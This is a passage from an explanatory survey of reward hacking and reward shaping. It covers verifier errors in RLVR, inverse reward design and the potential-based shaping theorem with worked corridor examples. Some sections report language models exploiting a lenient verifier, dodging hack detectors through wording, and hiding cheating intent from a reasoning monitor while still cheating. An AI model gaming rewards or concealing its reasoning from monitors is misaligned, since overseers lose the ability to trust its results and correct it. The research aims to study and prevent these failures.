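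A larger problem is that Tarek and Beheshti measured hacking with the same detectors that set the penalties. A model could therefore appear to hack less if it announced its answer in wording the phrase detector missed, or put surplus text after the reasoning tags, where the word count missed it.

### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

The answer checker can also be wrong. For example, code may pass every available test but fail on inputs the tests omit. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse training on such a checker, or verifier. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response but also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. If the task reward R is correctness, the model trains on the verifier's reward R + F, where F is an unintended reward of 1 for each hack.

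Let p be the share of responses the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 30% to 50%, the average reward goes up and correctness falls from 35% to 30%. In general, correctness falls while acceptance rises whenever

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

Moya and colleagues identify two influences on q. The first is "hack bias". Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so the more common they are, the more strongly training reinforces them. The second, "leakage", depends on how the model generalizes. An update that favours correct responses over rejected ones may also favour hacks over correct responses. Leakage can also favour correct responses over hacks, and if this effect is strong enough, the share of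 hacks shrinks.

The outcome therefore depends on how common hacks are at the start. In a simple simulation, reward and correctness both improved when hacks initially made up 10% of accepted responses. When the initial share was 30%, correctness rose and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout the recorded period.

The researchers then tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task that required replacing a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so a model that copied the hint would pass. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks (wrong responses that the verifier would accept) and 40% responses that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of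 the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

The training record cannot show whether the responses a verifier accepts are correct. Two tasks can have the same verifier even if every accepted response is correct in one and many are wrong in the other. Training produces the same rewards, responses and updates in both, so a monitor that uses only this record cannot tell them apart. The record would also be the same if the correct and wrong responses were swapped, so no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses. The proof does not rule out success by luck or by a good prior guess about which responses are wrong.

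Outside information can solve this problem. The researchers audited some accepted responses for correctness and used the results to push the model away from the hacks they found. They removed any part of this push that would speed up or slow down the growth in acceptance. Accepted responses are either correct or hacks, so any probability the push takes from hacks goes to correct responses. The model reached 97.2% correctness when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

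The result with partial auditing is encouraging because the theoretical guarantee assumes that audits cover every hack the model produces. But the audits were always accurate, and the task had only one planted shortcut. Auditing a long proof or a large program would be slower and less reliable, and auditing a random quarter of the responses might miss a rare exploit.

### Whether penalties remove the exploit or move it

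A penalty also adds outside information, but only about exploits its designer has thought of. In the 20 × 20 grid, a designer who saw the agent shuttling back and forth might penalize any move that immediately undoes the last one. The agent could then move right, down, left and up in a small square and still collect two bonuses every four steps, the same rate as before, without triggering the penalty.

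A penalty can also teach a model to avoid detection. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalized a coding model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model could avoid this penalty without changing its behaviour, and under strong optimization it continued to cheat but stopped revealing the intention.

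Penalties are therefore worth adding for exploits that a program can reliably recognize, such as text in the wrong place. To find out whether the penalties reduced cheating overall, the designer needs a check that wasn't used in training. Tarek and Beheshti used human and model judges to try to check this, but neither comparison settles the question.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

All these remedies try to improve the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead proposes changing how the agent interprets it. Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, so the agent should treat the reward as evidence of what they want and trust it less in situations they did not consider.

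The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour in the environment where the designer tested it:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in testing)

Here β is the designer's assumed competence. The agent uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from the written reward, the probability that each candidate is the true reward. If two candidates would have led to the same behaviour in testing, the test provides no evidence for one over the other.

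Suppose a designer tests a bonus of 0.3 in a corridor where the agent cannot step back from B. The agent walks straight to G with or without the bonus, so its success is no evidence that the designer values moves from A to B for their own sake. In the ordinary corridor, an agent that takes the reward literally circles, because 0.3 is above the threshold. If the agent instead considers two readings of the reward, one with the bonus and one without, and chooses the policy with the higher worst-case return, it walks straight to G. Walking straight returns at least 0.9 on either reading, while circling could return 0.

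Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's test maps contained dirt, grass and a target, and the written reward favoured dirt over grass. The later maps also contained lava, which the designer had forgotten. In one version, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain on the test maps, but on the later maps one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. An agent that took the reward literally could head for the lava as if it were the target. The agent that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned for the worst of them went to a target that both sensors identified as the target.

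It also entered lava less often when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on the three familiar terrains, because the classifier could misclassify lava as the target.

An agent this cautious avoids whatever its designer did not foresee, including good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. Their method also has to solve a planning problem for the candidate rewards it considers, and it treats each reward as a weighted sum of known features. It assumes that designers' mistakes are unsystematic, which is not true of a designer who consistently forgets the same kind of hazard.

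Later work took up the suggestion that an uncertain agent should ask its designer questions. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, had the system ask the designer to choose between candidate rewards, picking the questions whose answers would be most informative. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate reward for each test environment and inferred a common reward from them. Designers found this easier than writing one reward that worked in every environment. Both methods still relied on features that someone had chosen in advance, so the agent would miss any hazard that those features didn't capture.

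## Potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged

The bicycle agent learned to circle because its shaping reward had no penalty for riding away from the goal. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell gave a rule for setting the missing penalties. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s, usually as a guess at how promising that state is. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is the new potential, discounted by one step, minus the old one:

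F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares the potential to the height of a landscape. The agent gains reward by climbing and loses it by descending, so it gains nothing by going in circles.

Klassen's slides on the 1999 paper apply this to the short track where repeated round trips earned more than reaching the goal. The potentials along the track are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still gives −1 + 3 = 2, but a step back gives −1 − 3 = −4. A round trip therefore gives −2, the same as under the task reward alone.

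If F has this form, R + F has exactly the same optimal policies as R. This theorem holds for any Φ, however bad a guess it is. The basic version assumes that Φ stays fixed during training and is zero in any state that ends an episode.

### Potentials in the corridor

Suppose the designer of the two-step corridor sets Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ(G) = 0. With γ = 0.9, the rewards are:

| Step | Task reward | Shaping reward | Sum |
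|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B to G | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |

The direct route returns 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as without shaping. Each lap between A and B returns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so circling forever still returns 0.

The 0.5 penalty for entering the goal from B cancels the 0.45 the agent received for reaching B, because the penalty comes one step later and is worth 0.45 after discounting. The agent receives the same penalty whether it leaves B for G or for A.

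The other behaviours keep their order too:

| Behaviour at B | Return from A | Shaped return from A | Return from B | Shaped return from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forward | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Toss a fair coin each time (average) | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.840 | 0.340 |
| Back once, then forward | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Always back | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Shaping changes nothing from A, where the potential is 0, and lowers every return from B by 0.5.

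The size of the potential does not affect this result. With Φ(B) = 50, the agent gains 45 for reaching B and loses 50 for leaving it, and the direct route still returns 45 + 0.9 × (1 − 50) = 0.9. By contrast, the plain bonus for moving from A to B made circling the best policy once the bonus exceeded 0.211.

However, the γ in the formula is essential. Suppose a designer leaves it out, giving the agent a bonus of Φ(B) for moving from A to B and subtracting the same amount when it leaves B. The penalty comes one step later, so discounting makes it slightly smaller than the bonus, and every lap gives a small net gain. Circling becomes the best policy once Φ(B) exceeds about 2.11.

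### Why the ranking of policies stands

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. So do γ²Φ(s₂) and −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on along the whole path. After T steps, only two terms remain:

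γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent continues forever, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term as long as the potentials stay within some fixed range. If the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero, the first term is also zero. In both cases the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did.

The agent's policy has no influence on where it starts, so every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount. Chance doesn't affect this, because if the shift is the same along every possible path, it is also the same on average. For every policy,

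V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where V′ and Q′ are the values under R + F. Subtracting the same number from every policy's return cannot change which return is highest.

Klassen's slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* prove the same result one step at a time. The optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values available one step later:

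Q\*(s, a) = average of [R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Here the maximum is over the actions a′ available at s′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for a task with reward R + F, and its solution is Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so the best action remains the best. At B in the corridor, for example, the value of stepping forward falls from 1 to 0.5, and the value of stepping back falls from 0.81 to 0.31.

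The gap between those two actions is still 0.19. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes from 2025, points out that a policy's shortfall from the best possible value is the same with and without potential-based shaping. A policy that is nearly optimal under R + F is therefore just as close to optimal under R.

Potential-based shaping also meets one of Skalse and colleagues' conditions for ruling out reward hacking, because every policy has the same expected return under F. That return is −Φ(start), or the average of this if the start state varies. An agent that raises its expected return under R + F therefore also raises its expected return under R by the same amount. This guarantee covers only the effect of adding F, so R itself may still be flawed.

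The theorem guarantees that no policy can gain an advantage by looping. Bahrpeyma notes that this is weaker than the claim, sometimes used to explain the theorem, that a cycle earns no shaping reward. For instance, a corridor lap that starts at B earns −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.45 = −0.095 in shaping rewards. With negative potentials, the agent can earn a reward for standing still. In a state with Φ = −10, each step of waiting gives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. Waiting forever earns a discounted total of 10 in shaping rewards, but so does every other path from that state, including the one straight to the goal.

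### What the converse rules out

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse. For any states, actions and discount factor, if no potential can produce F, then F misleads the agent under some transition probabilities and some task reward R. In the version of the theorem in *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R in such a case.

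An F that is not potential-based can still be harmless in some tasks. A bonus of 0.1 for moving from A to B is not potential-based, but it leaves the best policy unchanged in the corridor, where the goal is worth 1. If the goal were worth only 0.4, the direct route would return 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 and circling would return 0.53, so the same bonus would lead the agent to circle. A designer who wants a guarantee before knowing the task therefore needs a potential-based F.

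In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) give a test for whether F could have come from a potential. They call a reward conservative if every endless path from the same start has the same return. A path that reaches a final state counts as endless if the agent then stays there. The term comes from physics, where a force such as gravity is conservative because the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route. They prove that a reward is conservative exactly when it comes from a bounded potential.

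The corridor bonus of 0.1 fails this test because it returns 0.1 on the direct route and 0.526 when the agent circles, a difference of 0.426. If the direct route earns more task reward than circling, but by less than 0.426, adding the bonus makes circling the better choice. A task with this kind of reversal can be constructed whenever F gives different returns to two paths from the same start and the agent can choose between them.

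The 1999 converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the world works, so any action might lead from any state to any other. In a grid world, this includes jumping between distant squares. Jenner and colleagues show that ruling out such jumps usually doesn't make more kinds of F safe. They assume only that when a state can lead to two different next states, separate actions could lead to each. If the designer knows that an agent moves between neighbouring squares, but not where the walls are, potential-based rewards are still the only safe additive rewards.

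Bahrpeyma warns that the converse does not mean all useful shaping must be potential-based, since other forms can be safe under additional assumptions. A designer who knows more about the task can therefore choose from more forms of shaping. The designer then has to check that the assumptions hold, whereas a potential-based reward needs no such check for a new maze or a new goal.

### An older result in operations research

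The half of the theorem that guarantees safety is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Porteus published a similar result in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and resource allocation, in his 1975 paper *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*. He wanted to convert a decision problem into an equivalent one that took less work to solve. In that setting, the planner already knows the transition probabilities and rewards, and the difficulty is computing a solution.

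According to *Reward Shaping*, Porteus called this the transformation method and also described changes to the transition probabilities that preserve the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell re-established the result for reward shaping and added the partial converse.

Equivalent rewards can look quite different. The shaped corridor rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and −0.5 rank every policy in the same order as the original rewards of 0, 1 and 0, but someone who saw only the shaped rewards might conclude that the designer valued reaching B almost as much as reaching G. Jenner and colleagues propose a rule for picking one standard representative from each family of rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping, so that people can compare rewards without being misled by these differences.

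### Choosing the potential

The theorem holds for any potential, including useless ones, so a designer still has to find one that helps. If Φ is zero everywhere, for example, F is zero too.

The most obvious choice for the potential Φ is minus the distance to the goal, which rises as the agent approaches. But straight-line distance can be a poor guide if there are obstacles, because an agent right next to the goal may still have to walk a long way around a wall. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a paper on navigation, describes earlier work on small mazes in which a learned representation that took obstacles into account gave better shaping results than the standard version.

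If a task has stages, the designer can base the potential on how many of them the agent has completed. In the Lego task, the potential might rise when the arm grasps the brick and rise again when it lifts it. An arm that dropped the brick would lose the potential it had gained, so it could not accumulate reward by repeatedly dropping the brick and picking it up. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses a reward machine, which is a diagram of a task's stages and the events that lead from one to another, and assigns a potential to each stage. When the agent's sensors leave it unsure which stage it has reached, the method averages the stages' potentials, weighted by the probability of each stage. If an agent has a 70% probability of being in a stage with a potential of 0.5 and a 30% probability of being in one with a potential of 0, its potential is 0.35.

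The ideal potential is the optimal value function V\*, which gives the best expected return from each state. If Φ = V\*, the optimal value under R + F is V\* − V\* = 0 in every state. The average shaped reward for an action is then

average of [R + γV\*(s′)] − V\*(s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

This is zero for the best action, and for any worse action it is minus the return lost by choosing it. In the corridor, V\* is 0.9 at A, 1 at B and 0 at G. With these potentials, stepping from A to B gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and stepping from B to G gives 1 − 1 = 0. Stepping back from B to A gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. The agent no longer needs to look ahead, because the immediate reward already includes each action's effect on future rewards.

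Designers have to approximate V\*, because anyone who knew it would already have solved the task. Distance and completed stages are rough estimates of V\*. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* recounts that Ng, Harada and Russell singled out V\* as an especially good potential but noted that a potential very different from V\* can still be useful.

A program can also learn the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that processes both images and text to help estimate how close each state is to the goal. The model can misjudge a scene, but an error in the potential does not change the ranking of policies. If the trainer added the model's estimate directly to the reward as a bonus, the same error could reward the agent for seeking out misleading scenes.

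*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) applies the idea to a language model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. An ideal potential would rise with each valid step and drop sharply at the first error. The shaping reward would then be positive for valid steps, negative at the error and zero afterwards. The researchers don't have the true value function, so they use this ideal reward only as a model of good feedback on individual steps. They don't claim the theorem's guarantee for their actual reward.

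### The 1999 gridworld experiments

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* tested potentials on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. At each step, the agent tried to move north, south, east or west. It succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise moved in a random direction. Each step gave a reward of −1, with no discounting, so the best policy reached the goal in the fewest steps on average.

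From most squares, trying to move towards the goal brings the agent about 0.8 squares closer, because the random moves roughly cancel out. Reaching a goal d squares away should therefore take about d/0.8 steps. This gave the researchers an estimate of the value function:

Φ₀(s) = −d/0.8

Here d is the Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical moves to the goal. On a 10 × 10 grid, the starting corner is 18 moves from the goal, so its potential is −22.5.

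The researchers compared no shaping, shaping with Φ₀ and shaping with half of Φ₀. Under the task reward alone, every step gives a reward of −1, whichever direction the agent moves. With Φ₀, trying to move towards the goal gives an average reward of about 0, and trying to move away gives about −2. Half of Φ₀ is wrong by a factor of two, but trying to move towards the goal still gives a higher average reward than trying to move away, about −0.5 compared with −1.5.

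In a second task, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state had to include the flags collected so far, since the best direction depends on which flag comes next. The first potential was

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals the agent has completed and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. It treats the five subgoals, the last of which is the goal itself, as equally long stretches and assumes that the agent is halfway through its current one. If t were 50, the potential would start at −45 and rise by 10 with each flag. An agent wandering between flags would receive no shaping reward at all. The researchers also tried a second potential that estimated the remaining steps more finely.

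The paper's abstract reports that such potentials, based on distance and subgoals, can substantially reduce learning time. But the experiments are a favourable test, because a person can write a good estimate of V\* in one line for a small grid with known movement probabilities. This is rarely possible for a robot arm or a long written proof.

### Potentials as starting guesses

Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a common type of learner, potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the learner's initial estimates. The learner is tabular, meaning that it stores each Q estimate separately. In symbols, the Q-learning update is

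Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward just received and α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives shaping rewards based on Φ. The other receives none, but its initial estimates are higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. If both have the same experiences, they make identical updates.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the two learners have made identical updates so far, so the unshaped learner's estimates still exceed the shaped learner's by Φ. Let Q be the shaped learner's estimates. Its next correction, before multiplying by α, is

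r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

For the unshaped learner, the correction is

r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These contain the same terms. The next update is therefore identical too, and so is every one after it.

The corridor shows this with full-size updates (α = 1). Both learners walk straight from A to G twice:

| Estimate | Shaped learner: start, first trip, second trip | Unshaped learner: start, first trip, second trip |
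|---|---|---|
| Forward at A | 0, 0.45, 0.9 | 0, 0.45, 0.9 |
| Forward at B | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 1 |
| Back at B | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The estimates at B always differ by 0.5, which is Φ(B), but they change by the same amounts. Unlike in the plain corridor, the first step raises the estimate at A to 0.45, because one learner receives a shaping reward and the other already has a positive estimate at B.

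The two learners must also choose actions in the same way to keep having the same experiences. Wiewiora proved that they do if their choices depend only on the differences between the Q values in a state. This covers greedy choice, which always takes the action with the highest value, and ε-greedy choice, which does the same except for an occasional random action. It also covers Boltzmann softmax, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. With softmax, both learners would step forward at B with a probability of 62% after the first trip.

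An action-selection rule that depends on the absolute size of the Q values would break the equivalence. If each action's probability were proportional to its Q value, the shaped learner would always step forward at B, where its estimates are 0.5 and 0. The unshaped learner, with estimates of 1 and 0.5, would step forward two-thirds of the time.

Wiewiora proved the result for Q-learning and stated that it extends to related methods such as Sarsa, which updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that it holds for every learning rule or for neural networks. Changing one estimate in a table leaves the others unchanged, but one update to a neural network can change the estimates for many states at once.

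The equivalence makes precise Laud's idea that shaping supplies prior knowledge. For a tabular learner, a fixed potential is an initial estimate of each state's value, which experience then corrects. Someone who controls only the potential can influence which routes the learner tries first, but cannot change what those routes are worth or give the learner a different goal.

Wiewiora concluded that when states can be listed in a table, designers should set the initial values to Φ instead of shaping the rewards. Shaping may still be useful when states vary continuously, as with the angle of a robot's joint, because there is no table to fill in. The potential can also use details of the state that the learner's representation leaves out. A poor choice of Φ can make learning very slow, whether Φ is used for shaping or as the initial values.

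## Conditions on the guarantee and ways to extend it

The theorem on potential-based shaping covers a single agent learning with a fixed potential that depends only on the current state and is zero wherever an episode ends. Training often departs from these conditions. A trainer may stop episodes after a time limit, revise the potential as the agent learns, or reward the agent for novelty, which depends on everything it has seen. Researchers have found ways to restore the guarantee in many of these cases, though one published fix turned out to be wrong.

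### The end of an episode

As in the proof of the theorem, the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps add up to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Only the first term can favour one policy over another, because an agent's actions affect where and when the episode ends. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this term can change the best policy.

In the corridor, if Φ(A) is 0, the direct route takes two steps and returns 0.9 + 0.81Φ(G). Circling never ends and returns 0, so it is the better policy when Φ(G) is below about −1.11. A designer could cause this by subtracting 2 from every potential, which keeps the differences between states the same but adds 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 to the reward for every step. If Φ(G) was also 0 before the subtraction, the direct route then returns 1.28, while circling earns the extra 0.2 forever and returns 2.

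Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first gives a total of 1,000γ and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no task reward whenever γ exceeds about 0.1.

Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step, but this only moves the problem back one step. The corridor agent would keep its shaping reward for reaching B, so the direct route would return 0.9 + 0.9Φ(B), and circling would be better whenever Φ(B) was below −1. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops does fix the problem, because the final step then cancels the shaping reward the agent has built up, whether positive or negative.

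The final state's potential must also be zero when a time limit ends the episode. Suppose the trainer stops corridor episodes after three steps. A circling agent is then at B, and if B keeps its usual potential, the agent's return is 0.729Φ(B). This beats the direct route's 0.9 once Φ(B) exceeds about 1.23. The repair sets B's potential to zero only when the episode stops there. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* achieve the same result by subtracting the final state's potential as a separate term. Bahrpeyma adds that a learned potential must be explicitly set to zero at the end of the episode, because learning does not guarantee that value.

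Grześ also describes a case where a potential helps only if it is not zero at the end of a path. The R-max algorithm builds a model of its environment and treats any state it has not sampled enough as offering the highest possible return. The paths it plans stop at these unknown states, so their potentials determine which ones it explores first. If those potentials are all zero, even an accurate potential elsewhere has no effect on exploration. Earlier work had required potentials at least as high as the true values. Grześ traced this requirement to a term added by mistake, and proved that the potentials of unknown states only need to be non-negative for R-max to stay optimistic about them.

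### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the potential can change while the agent is learning. The shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The agent receives credit for a state on arrival and pays back the same potential on leaving, even if the designer has changed that state's potential in the meantime. The terms then cancel as before, provided the potentials stay within a fixed range and the final one is zero.

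If the two values differ, the guarantee fails. Suppose a program uses 1.0 as B's value on arrival and 0.5 on departure. Arriving at B adds 0.9 and leaving it subtracts 0.5, so each lap is worth 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Circling forever returns about 2.37, compared with 1.35 for the direct route.

This mistake is easy to make with stored experience, because many algorithms record past steps and train on each of them repeatedly. Suppose Φ(B) rises from 0.5 to 1.0, and a program updates the credit for arriving at B in its stored steps but not the debit for leaving. The learner then trains on exactly the faulty rewards above. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this from recalculating both the credit and the debit with the current potential, which is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential until the next revision. Recalculating both keeps the best policy the same, but the values the agent is trying to learn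 shift with every revision. At B, for example, the value of stepping forward would drop from 0.5 to 0. The theorem does not establish how well a neural network learns despite such shifts.

Bahrpeyma also narrows the theorem's scope when the potential depends on the learner, for example on its current value estimates. The proof then applies to a larger problem whose states include those estimates, and does not by itself guarantee that the original task's best policies are unchanged.

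Devlin and Kudenko tested potentials that never settle. Their agent had to find its way through a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a square, the program gave that square a new random potential between 0 and 50. In a second version, the upper limit was the square's distance from the goal, so the shaping encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, the agents learned the 41-step route with both kinds of shaping, though more slowly than without shaping. Devlin and Kudenko present this as a counterexample to a view they attribute to Laud, that the agent can settle only after the potential does.

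They also proved that Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial estimates does not hold when the potential changes during training, because initial estimates are set before those changes occur. Someone who controls a changing potential can therefore influence what the agent tries throughout training, but not which policy is best.

### Advice about actions

A person may know what to do in a situation without knowing how promising the situation is. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that such knowledge is hard to express as a potential. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives that action a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second, the undiscounted shaping reward for that step is 1 − 1 = 0, so it doesn't encourage the action.

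The potential in this example depends on the action as well as the state, an idea that Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced in 2003. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, give its shaping reward as

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The 2003 paper calls this look-ahead advice because it depends on the next action, a′. A look-back version uses the previous action instead, so a program can calculate the reward before the agent chooses its next action. According to Harutyunyan and colleagues, the 2003 paper worked out the theory only for look-ahead advice.

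With look-ahead advice, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. Advice in favour of an action therefore lowers that action's learned value. Suppose a designer gives stepping forward at B a potential of 0.5 and every other action 0. Under the best policy, the learned value of stepping forward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while stepping back is still worth 0.81. An agent that picked the action with the larger learned value would step back, against the designer's advice. To avoid this, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) to each action's learned value before choosing, which restores the comparison to 1 against 0.81.

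Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) tried to let experts give any reward they liked as advice and have a program find the matching potential. While the agent learns the main task, the program learns a second value function, Φ, from the negative of the advice. Once this has settled, the Bellman equation gives

Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γ × average Φ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives an average shaping reward equal to the advice. On the 20 × 20 grid where the plain bonus had trapped an agent in a cycle, an agent using this method learned faster than one without shaping. The method also beat the alternatives at pole balancing.

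The researchers claimed that the best policy would stay the same if Φ started at zero, because only its initial value would bias the agent's choices. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this is mistaken, because the shaping rewards from any time t onward add −Φ at time t to the return, not −Φ at the start of training, and by then Φ reflects the advice. The claim was also suspect because a shaping reward equal to the advice can mislead the agent just as a plain bonus can.

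Suppose the advice in the corridor is 0.3 for each move from A to B, and Φ has settled while the agent walks straight to G. Then Φ for stepping back at B is 0.9 × (−0.3) = −0.27. Stepping back appears to be worth 0.81 + 0.27 = 1.08, more than the 1 for stepping forward, so the agent turns back. The original experiments did not test misleading advice. When Behboudian and colleagues repeated them with the same helpful advice, the method again sped up learning.

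They corrected the method by adding the current Φ back before the agent chooses. In the corridor, this lowers the apparent value of stepping back from 1.08 to 0.81. But the correction also cancels helpful advice, and in their experiments the corrected agent learned no faster with good advice.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed a different method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns one set of values, Q, from the task reward and another, Φ, from the advice, and chooses the action with the largest

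Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 on a fixed schedule. If both sets of values describe the policy the agent is following, this works like a plain bonus that fades. With advice of 0.3, the corridor agent circles until ξ falls below about 0.70, which brings 0.3ξ below the threshold of 0.211. It then walks to G. In the experiments, PIES sped up learning with good advice and still reached the best policy with misleading advice.

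The guarantee holds only once the advice has faded. A follow-up, *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), criticizes the fixed schedule because the agent may waste training on bad advice or have too little time to use good advice.

### Bonuses for novelty

Intrinsic motivation is a reward for exploring that comes from the agent's own experience instead of the task. An agent might receive a bonus for visiting a state it has rarely seen, or for reaching one that one of its neural networks fails to predict. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) explain in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* why the original theorem does not cover such bonuses. The same step may earn a large bonus the first time and almost none the hundredth, so a fixed function of the current state, the action and the next state cannot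 produce them.

An agent can pursue these bonuses instead of the task. In one case that Forbes and colleagues cite, an agent rewarded for encountering things it could not predict became "addicted" to a screen showing random images. Lowering the bonus until the problem disappears may also remove its benefits, and does not generally guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

Their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), gives the agent its bonuses as usual and deducts the total on the last step of the episode. They derive this by setting the potential at each time to the negative of the discounted sum of the bonuses still to come. The difference between successive potentials is then the current bonus, and the final potential adds the deduction.

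*Generalized Reward Matching* (GRM), a later method from the same group, lets the designer choose when to make the deductions, as Bahrpeyma describes. The deductions must cancel each bonus in full by the end of the episode, after adjusting for discounting, and no deduction can come before its bonus. Suppose the corridor agent receives 0.3 the first time it reaches B and 0.15 the second time, and makes one lap before finishing. The last column shows one schedule GRM allows, which deducts each bonus one step after the agent receives it.

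| Step | Task reward | Bonus | PBIM deduction | GRM deduction, one step later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B to G | 1 | 0 | 0.578 | 0.167 |

The return from A is 0.729 under both schedules, the same as without the bonuses. A later deduction must be larger to cancel the same bonus. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.3 on the first step of a 100-step episode would require a deduction of about 10,000 on the last step. With γ = 0.99, the deduction would be 0.81.

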